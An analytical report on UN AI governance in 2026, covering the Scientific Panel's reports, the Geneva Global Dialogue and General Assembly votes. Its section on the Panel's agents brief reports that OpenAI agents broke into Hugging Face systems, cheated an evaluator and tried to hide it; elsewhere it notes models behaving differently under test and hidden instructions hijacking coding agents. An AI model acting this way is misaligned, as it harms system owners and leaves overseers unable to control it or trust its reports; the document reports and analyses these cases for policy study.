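A long vacancy would come at a bad time. In 2027 the Panel is due to publish its first full report, and the second Dialogue is to meet in New York. The Dialogue's co-chairs have to consult governments on common understandings before the review of the Compact. They can do this without a Secretary-General, but with a weakened secretariat and nobody at the top of the UN to press reluctant governments.

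Who succeeds Guterres may matter more than a few weeks' delay. Critics quoted by The Straits Times say he has lost influence with both Washington and Moscow. A successor on better terms with the United States might persuade it to cooperate on something narrow, such as reporting AI incidents. But they might also decide that AI governance is not worth a quarrel with Washington, whose funding cuts have hit the UN hard.

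## Can a scientific panel give governments a common set of facts?

The Scientific Panel is meant to give every government the same basic facts about AI, including governments with no experts of their own to check what companies tell them. It produced a broad report in July 2026 and, in September, a brief on a single incident. Both contain facts that governments could use, but no government has to accept them.

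### How the Panel works

The UN General Assembly set the procedure for choosing the panel's members in resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria and invites applications, and governments can also nominate people. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 candidates, considering their expertise, discipline, region and gender, and how technologically developed their countries are. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

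The Assembly then appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so a Chinese member does not speak for China. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026 (Global Issues, *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*, 2026). The Assembly appointed them the following week over American opposition (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026).

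The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. The Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

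The Panel must write a summary report each year and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It synthesises existing research and does not test AI models itself. Its reports must leave out military AI and be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it is not supposed to tell governments to license those companies.

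The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion, and in 2027 they will draw on these summaries when they consult governments on common understandings. A finding can therefore reach an agreed UN text, but only if governments want it there. The Panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but governments do not edit the findings, which are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

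The resolution leaves out how the Panel should review drafts or settle disagreements, so the Panel's leaders have to write its rules while they produce its reports. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The developing countries had wanted governments to have more control.

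### Members, employers and money

The 40 members have 37 nationalities, and eight of them come from African countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Some members work outside their home countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists eight who hold posts at universities in the United States, only two of whom are American. A researcher from Senegal or Iran who works at an American university may bring knowledge of both places, but probably has less contact with officials at home.

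Four members work mainly for American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Among the other members, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own models, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. People inside companies know things that outsiders don't, so excluding them would deprive the Panel of that knowledge. However, the public needs to know what the Panel does when a member has a stake in a finding. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't require the UN to publish them.

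The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations by individual members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to these omissions in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They say the omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they want itemised declarations, rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding. Dignum broadly supports the idea of the Panel, having sat on the UN Advisory Body that proposed it.

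In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an allegation gives governments an easy reason to dismiss findings they dislike, even though it does not make those findings false. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would make the findings harder to dismiss.

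### The Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting. The members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They covered seven areas:

| Area | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could finish was doubling every four to seven months |
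| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, alongside clinics that could treat them |
| The economy | Young American workers in jobs exposed to AI saw relative employment fall by about 15%, but Danish data showed almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
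| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real effects |

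The figure most relevant to international talks is each country's share of computing power. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. These shares count clusters by location, so a French company renting servers in Texas adds to the American share, while an American company's data centre in the Gulf does not. They are therefore only a rough guide to who controls the clusters or which models were trained on them.

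American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

The Panel argues that giving other countries access to these models would not close the gap. A government may be able to use a foreign model but not inspect it, adapt it or test it in local languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry with no one to test the system might discover such an error only after it harmed a patient.

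The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Testing is getting harder because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Officials mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either decide with little evidence or wait until it may be too late to act.

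In its July report, the Panel expected AI agents to "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By December, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best argument for thematic briefs is that a yearly report can't keep up with this pace.

### How the Panel treats doubt and disagreement

The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers cannot tell which points members disagreed on, or how many disagreed.

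Tucker and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because the Panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement. They also want calibrated language, as in climate reports, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The Panel uses "may" and "could" without defining them.

This criticism is right about the members but less so about the research. In economics, the Panel presents conflicting forecasts of AI's effect, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also lists subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including the labour market, the environment, and how much AI helps people make biological weapons.

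Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel warns against relying on companies' own safety tests, yet uses evidence from companies or groups close to them. This criticism applies best to the passage on Anthropic's Mythos model, which found old flaws in widely used software, because the Panel drew much of that passage from Anthropic's own publications. It applies less to the main charts on AI progress, which use data from two non-profit research groups, Epoch AI and METR.

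Haste caused some smaller problems. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, without naming a country. The full text gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and counts from 1940. The Panel also repeats that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The UN's Advisory Body had found only that 118 countries were in none of seven selected initiatives. Neither error changes the main findings, but a report meant to settle facts has to get such details right.

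The largest omission is military AI, which the resolution excludes from the Panel's work. The Panel applied the same exclusion to chemical and biological misuse when that misuse is military. Governments therefore have no UN assessment of some of the uses that worry them most.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", whereas the Panel's describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording into policy and overlook who is responsible, but acknowledges that the Panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

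The ban on prescription has proved difficult to follow. The Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and calls a UN platform for talks between companies, states and scientists "one promising option". Both statements are reasonable, but they are advice, and a government that opposes UN governance could fairly complain that the Panel had exceeded its mandate.

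### The brief on AI agents

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*. It examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the brief's summary, no person directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and wider research.

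The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options, not recommendations. In this respect the brief follows the mandate more closely than the July report did. The press release is less restrained and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

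In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the breach happened but dispute its cause. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They blame OpenAI's security and oversight, and think describing agents as "cheating" shifts responsibility from the company to the software. They would start with legal liability.

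The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent with a system that is also hard to control. The Panel's press release also names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability. But the emphasis affects policy. If poor security was the main cause, existing law may be enough. If training produces agents that hide what they do, even a careful company could fail, and governments would need better tests and perhaps limits on deployment. Experts had a detailed, shared account of the incident and still disagreed about the remedy.

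### The International AI Safety Report

Before the Panel was set up, governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a global assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated people to an advisory panel that gives technical feedback but does not approve the text.

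The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks and how to manage them. The Panel has a wider subject, which includes farming, schools and narrow medical systems, and a stronger claim to represent the world because the General Assembly appointed it. The two also differ from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science:

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
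|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
| Authors | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints | A chair and a large team of researchers | Hundreds of scientists, many of whom governments nominate |
| Subject | Benefits and harms of civilian AI | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Climate change |
| Frequency | Yearly, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly | Main assessment every six or seven years |
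| Role of governments | Hear the findings | Nominate people who comment on drafts | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line |

The two AI reports overlap a good deal. The Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Agreement between them should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

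Bengio's position in both groups brings experience and saves time, but it adds to the suspicion that the Panel's priorities follow those of its best-known members. At a discussion of the Safety Report in February, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Seven months later the Panel devoted its first brief to agents. The overlap is weak evidence of bias, because the Hugging Face breach was an obvious subject for any such panel. An explanation of how the Panel chooses its topics would help address the suspicion.

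The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single report could be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once, and recommended several complementary reports. It suggested that the UN produce the one with deep government involvement. States instead created a UN panel whose text governments cannot change.

### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

Supporters and critics quickly called the Panel an "IPCC for AI", as Chatham House noted in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Despite the nickname, the two bodies differ most in the role governments play in their reports. IPCC scientists write long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from member governments then go through the summary sentence by sentence, often for days, until none of them objects. Governments accept the chapters without editing them line by line, and the scientists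 can reject any change to the summary that contradicts the chapters.

Once governments have approved the wording, they find it harder to reject the science later. A delegate who has argued over a sentence and accepted it can't easily call it foreign propaganda at the next climate conference. Officials from small countries also learn the science by taking part.

Government approval of a summary takes time and sometimes removes content. In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from the summary of a climate report, because the grouping could affect who had to cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

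The Panel's July report would probably have lost some of its more useful sentences this way. It includes a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and it warns that concentrated computing power could undermine democracy. China might have objected to the first, and the United States to the second. A report on AI that took years to approve would also describe models no longer in use.

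*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, suggested a middle option, an advisory council that would approve reports by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. No single country could have blocked a finding, but states did not adopt the proposal. Full government approval seems poorly suited to facts that change every few months, but it might suit definitions, which last longer. If governments approved a shared definition of an AI incident, for instance, they could use it for years.

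### Do shared facts change what states do?

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts influence states. He described "epistemic communities", which are networks of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their interests lie, so they turn to these specialists. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments start to see the problem in similar ways, and their policies converge. Haas applied the idea to the ozone layer, where scientists and officials who agreed that certain chemicals were dangerous helped bring about the 1987 treaty to protect it.

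AI meets some of these conditions. Most governments are uncertain about it and have few experts. But specialists agree less about AI than atmospheric scientists did about ozone, as the argument over OpenAI's agents shows. Companies also hold much of the evidence. The United States and China already have firm ideas about their interests, so Haas's theory would predict that a scientific panel would influence smaller governments more than the two that matter most for frontier AI.

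Climate policy shows that states can accept the science and still disagree. In October 2018 governments, including those of the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, these four states refused to let the conference "welcome" the report because they did not want to endorse the policies others would base on it.

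Governments could also use the figure on computing power to support different policies. American officials can accept that two countries hold about 90% and conclude that others should buy American technology. Chinese officials can use the same number to argue against export controls, and African governments can use it to ask for a fund. An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with the Panel that countries relying on foreign models may lose control over them, but doubts that a UN fund would fix this, because locally owned data centres may still depend on Nvidia's chips and American cloud services.

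Facts are more likely to change policy where governments already want the same thing but lack information. Incident reporting is a good candidate. The Panel found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, so even rivals have a selfish reason to exchange reports.

When the July report came out, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," and Gill called its findings "independently verified", according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. Gill's phrase is too strong, because the Panel reviewed other people's studies but did not repeat them.

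Governments have begun to refer to the Panel. In September, Brazil's president complained that technology companies were bypassing it, which expressed support for the Panel but did not use its findings. France argued at the Security Council that AI makes specialist knowledge easier to obtain, which was similar to what the Panel had reported in July. But other researchers had also reached this conclusion, so France may not have relied on the Panel.

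The next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel's influence will be easier to judge then, by whether governments use its findings when they discuss common understandings.

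## What did the first Global Dialogue produce?

The Scientific Panel presented its July report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting produced a public record of what many governments want the UN to do about AI, and two ambassadors' view of where those governments agree. It did not produce an agreed text, because governments had decided a year earlier not to negotiate one there.

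### Who came and who could speak

In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly gave the Dialogue the modest task of having governments and others discuss international cooperation and compare what had worked. The Assembly set seven subjects, including safety, human rights, open-source AI and ways to make different national rules work together, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped these into four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. Military AI was outside the mandate, but Guterres called in his opening speech for a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

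López and Tammsaar consulted widely for about six months before the Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

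Accounts of the attendance differ. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163. The higher figures may be registrations, since Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered. On either count, more than four fifths of the UN's members sent someone.

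Senior leaders and countries representing a group had five minutes each to speak, and other governments had three, after which the microphone switched off. The foreign minister of the Republic of the Congo was cut off while explaining how the meeting would help to form a global consensus, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. About thirty speakers spoke before the first government session ran out of time. The rest had to wait until the next afternoon, when the programme allowed 90 minutes. The Group of 77 had asked in April for a single, longer session, but 163 delegations speaking for three minutes each would have needed more than eight hours.

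Companies, researchers and campaigners had their own session, also with three minutes each. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* says that they had few chances to talk directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented.

China sent its minister of industry and information technology. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and preserving liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as staying outside the Dialogue or on its edge. The second description is fairer, since the United States did send a speaker, but a government that wanted the meeting to matter would have sent someone more senior.

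### Why the meeting ended in a summary

On the first day, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would end in a joint statement. López replied that the co-chairs would write a summary and governments would decide on common understandings in 2027, according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

While drafting resolution 79/325, governments considered a negotiated declaration but dropped the idea. One reason is that they could hardly have written a declaration on AI in two days unless they had settled most of it beforehand, as they do for the AI summits. The resolution itself had taken them more than seven months to agree on. Politics probably mattered more. Nobody has to approve a co-chairs' summary, so no government can block it and none has to defend it at home. This made the meeting safer for the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, and for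 any government that had not yet worked out a position.

The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries benefit, so governments need to invest, cooperate and widen access to technology.
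- Governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for working together.

This is milder than what many governments had asked for. The G77 and China wanted technology transfer, but the summary refers to "access to relevant technologies". China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, a much bigger role than convening meetings. The EU wanted AI to rest on international human rights law, but the summary uses the word "consider", and a government can consider human rights and then do something else. In each case the co-chairs chose words that the other side could probably accept.

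That makes the summary a useful guide to what a common text might look like in 2027, but weak evidence that governments would accept one. They did not negotiate its wording, so they did not have to object to particular sentences and show what they would not accept.

### What governments asked the Dialogue to do

The statements governments submitted for the Dialogue's website are often fuller than their speeches. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, ran out of time during the last of the group's four requests, but the G77 has published the whole text. Nobody asked governments to give up anything, so the statements are little evidence of what they would give up.

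| Speaker | Main requests or themes |
|---|---|
| EU | Base discussion on independent science, clarify opportunities and risks, and keep working together |
| G77 and China | Connect talks to practical help, through partnerships, finance, technology transfer and stronger institutions |
| China | Develop frameworks and standards based on broad consensus, and support open-source AI |
| United States | Emphasised adoption, growth and liberty |
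| Finland | Described the Dialogue as an "inclusive forum" for governments and others |
| Kenya | Bring together the results of other forums, including the AI summits and the African Union |
| Lesotho | Build skills, promote openness, and help countries organise scattered public data for use in AI |
| Luxembourg | Prepare to write binding rules where voluntary principles fall short |

The EU and the developing countries would judge the meeting differently. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's statement, defines success as greater clarity and a willingness to continue, which the meeting arguably achieved. For the G77 and China, success means more developing countries getting knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships. Two days of speeches could not achieve this, and it will take years to find out whether the Dialogue has helped.

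Some of the most practical requests were about safety, and they came from governments that usually disagree. The EU said information about frontier AI needs to be shared quickly. Cambodia wanted regulators to cooperate on monitoring incidents so that countries could learn from each other's problems. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China helped to set up, proposed sharing risk-assessment tools and safety-test data. The co-chairs did not mention any of this in their four areas of convergence. Safety cooperation may be a better starting point than some of the areas they listed, because officials could begin with a common form for reporting incidents.

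Many speakers also wanted national rules to be "interoperable", or able to work together. Kenya described this as a common baseline for safety, and Costa Rica warned that it must not force every country to adopt the same laws. For example, a regulator in Nairobi might accept a test report from Seoul but still decide for itself whether to allow the product. Speakers mostly endorsed the idea without choosing a test or a document to start with.

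### Human rights and access

In October 2026 the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns published the most detailed analysis of the statements so far, on EJIL: Talk!. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the G77 and China, and no reference to human rights in those of the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments are divided over whether to build AI governance on human rights.

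The evidence for a division between rich and developing countries is weaker than this may suggest. Uruguay appears on both sides, since its delegation delivered both the G77's statement and its own. A statement for more than 130 countries and China leaves out whatever any important member dislikes. Several members raised human rights when they spoke for themselves. Qatar called respect for human rights a fundamental principle, Botswana wanted ethical rules that protected them, and Eswatini wanted algorithms to comply with them. Leaving human rights out of a statement also does not prove opposition to them, since Japan did so despite being a democracy that signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy.

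Governments still disagree about how much weight human rights should have. The G77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and listed transparency, human oversight and protection against discrimination as principles that countries need help to put into practice. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online, wants the Dialogue grounded in human rights law and warns of unlawful surveillance and censorship, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. A government that monitors its citizens with AI could accept the G77 and China's approach much more easily.

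The recurring theme of the statements was access to AI and countries' ability to set conditions on it. Ayalew and colleagues see more hope for commitments on this theme because it fits the UN's development work.

Governments mean different things by access. Costa Rica told the meeting that access alone is not inclusion, because a country can import AI systems and have no say in how they work. The G77 and China wanted the capacity to develop and govern AI. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026)). Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, uses the same term to mean technological self-sufficiency. A promise of "access" could therefore cover a training course, a cheap Chinese model or an American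 data centre.

Funding would make the promise more specific, and Guterres told the meeting that he would soon send governments his recommendations for a global AI fund. When a reporter asked how large it would be, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, could not give a number, but she expected the fund to exist by the next Dialogue.

### Is it useful to talk without negotiating?

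Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, think the format falls short of what less powerful countries and communities need. Researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms that speakers described, so another discussion added little. The UN cannot turn the discussion into obligations or hold powerful companies to account. Aneja and Gupta also object that the meeting treated more access to AI as good in itself and paid too little attention to who profits from it. They want later meetings to separate questions that still need debate from harms that are already well understood, and to set expectations for governments and companies on those harms, such as mandatory disclosure.

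Supporters reply that the Dialogue has a different purpose. It is meant to complement other forums, not to centralise their work, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Gill calls it a "dialogue of dialogues". Ayalew and colleagues see it as a space where governments can compare and contest their approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible. Tammsaar also hoped it would reduce fragmentation. These aims don't require a treaty. A small country, for example, can learn about another's rules without promising to copy them.

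The critics of the July meeting have the better case. Three-minute speeches let participants state their positions but not compare them. To make two sets of rules compatible, officials have to find out where they conflict, and that takes technical work between the annual meetings. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened later that month were more positive, and several called the outcome a glass half full. Some saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

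Compulsory rules would not be a realistic alternative for this body, though, because the United States would probably have opposed the text or stayed away if the Dialogue had tried to negotiate them. Baerbock argued, more practically, that groups of countries can act without waiting for all 193 UN member states. She said India, for example, had told the makers of the chatbot Grok that they could not operate there while it let users digitally undress women in photographs. The company soon disabled the feature. India could do this because it is a huge market. Smaller countries such as Saint Lucia lack that leverage, so they have more to gain from acting together.

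### How far governments agreed

The Dialogue made the most progress on shared facts. Delegates had the Scientific Panel's report on their chairs, and several governments used it straight away, though they tended to pick the findings that supported their positions. The G77 and China said the report confirmed developing countries' long-standing concerns, and cited its findings on the concentration of computing power and skills. Spain stressed the speed of AI and the growing cyber and biological risks. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power, which is close to the Panel's figure for the largest known clusters.

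Governments agreed on no new wording. The co-chairs worded the four areas of convergence themselves, and most of these resemble texts that the General Assembly had already adopted in 2024.

The Dialogue made a little progress towards shared practice. The organisers opened an online Partnerships Hub, where governments and others can list projects and look for partners. UN agencies also expanded a directory of their own AI work, presented in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A UNESCO official said that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body, so the UN's own work is fragmented too. Directories can prevent some duplication, but they do not get governments to test or report in the same way.

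Child safety may come closer to that. Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test AI systems for child safety before children could use them, stop the systems from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. Tammsaar thought governments could put political differences aside on this subject, and G7 leaders had made similar promises in June. But when AFP's reporter asked whether the pledge was ready for endorsement, none of the officials gave a date.

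The Dialogue produced no binding rules and had no mandate to write any. Luxembourg and Eswatini argued that voluntary principles were not enough. Luxembourg's main example was military AI, which the Dialogue is not supposed to discuss.

### The second session, in New York

The next Dialogue is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. In October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. South Korea belongs to the US-led group Pax Silica, as does El Salvador, whose vice president mentioned his country's membership in Geneva while praising international cooperation. So far, American partners have not had to choose between belonging to that group and taking a leading role in the UN's talks.

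Gill's office will take over coordination of the secretariat from the ITU and UNESCO, which gives him more influence over the agenda than he had in Geneva. Before the meeting, the Scientific Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and which kinds of governance are effective, according to Tanner and colleagues.

López said the common understandings due in 2027 would build on the Geneva summary and the Panel's work. If Williams and Cha stay close to the summary, they may well get consensus on a text that changes very little. A text that defined an AI incident, or named a contact point in each government for urgent warnings, would be harder to agree on but much more useful.

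They may not get many more chances. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Panel has a three-year term and that the General Assembly has so far guaranteed only one more session of the Dialogue. Switzerland opens the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 June, seven weeks after that session, and governments with something to announce may prefer to save it for the summit.

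## Do UN votes on AI show states moving together or apart?

General Assembly decisions on AI show fairly clearly that the United States has turned against a larger UN role, but they are weaker evidence that the other members are moving apart. Governments could describe their positions on AI in Geneva without accepting or rejecting a text, whereas in the Assembly they have to let a text pass, vote on it or stay away. Until August 2025 the Assembly adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without opposition. In February 2026 it voted on the Scientific Panel's members, with two states against, and that November its Second Committee split three ways over a Russian draft.

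### The General Assembly's decisions since 2024

| Date | Who led it | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | United States | Resolution 78/265, on safe AI for sustainable development | Adopted without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | China | Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | Adopted without a vote |
| 25 July 2025 | Tajikistan | AI and sustainable development in Central Asia | Adopted unanimously |
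| 26 August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted by consensus |
| 12 February 2026 | Secretary-General Guterres, who proposed the names | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | Approved, 117 to 2 |
| Late November 2026 | Russia | Draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue | Approved in committee only, 79 to 57 |

Co-sponsoring a draft resolution is a stronger sign of support than letting it pass. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American text of March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and Morning Star reports that China was one of them. The United States supported China's resolution that July. For a few months the two main AI powers backed each other's texts at the UN, though neither text required much of them.

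Tajikistan's resolution called for even less. The Times of Central Asia's *UN Adopts AI Resolution for Central Asia at Tajikistan's Initiative* (2025) reports that the Assembly adopted it unanimously. Tajikistan later persuaded the Assembly to proclaim an international day for AI. According to International Diplomat, it falls on 31 August, the date of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth research project that gave the field its name. Agreement on such subjects is very weak evidence of whether governments could agree on testing frontier models.

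Governments may object to parts of even an uncontroversial UN text. According to a UN summary, the United States dissociated itself from all of another resolution at the meeting that dealt with Central Asia. It opposed a reference to the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, and thought the UN was creating too many international theme days.

Resolution 79/325 mattered more because it set up two institutions. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the consensus as a sign of broad support and a commitment to work together. The next vote showed that this overstated at least one government's support.

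### The vote on the Panel's members

The Assembly approved Guterres's 40 nominees to the Panel by 117 votes to 2, according to an Associated Press story carried by LexisNexis (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against. The United States objected to the Panel itself, arguing that it went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence. Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still joined it.

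The United States had let the Assembly create the same Panel without a vote six months earlier, but its silence then was not support.

Votes on military AI, which the Assembly handles separately, provide similar evidence. The United States voted for a resolution on the subject in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States warned that the 2025 resolution could lead towards a global governance regime with centralised control over AI. These two votes are better evidence of a changed position than votes on different subjects, because differences between the texts explain less of the change in vote.

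The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the Panel because it objected to one member, the Russian AI governance expert Andrei Neznamov. Its abstention therefore had little to do with whether the UN should assess AI.

In all, 74 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote, but they were not necessarily opponents. Small missions cannot cover every meeting, delegates skip votes whose result is certain, and members far enough behind on their UN dues lose their vote. The February result shows that very few governments were willing to oppose the Panel openly, but it is less useful for estimating how many wanted it.

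### What Russia proposed in November

Russia's draft had 13 paragraphs and four co-sponsors: Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Its stated purpose was to take stock of the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue through a negotiation among governments, and to confirm members' support for both. The draft left out military AI.

Accounts of the UN's proposed role differ. EconoTimes describes the draft as affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency that relied on Russia's UN mission, describes a "central coordinating role" in the global discussion. The difference matters because almost every government accepts that the UN can host meetings, but a central role is closer to what China wants and the United States rejects.

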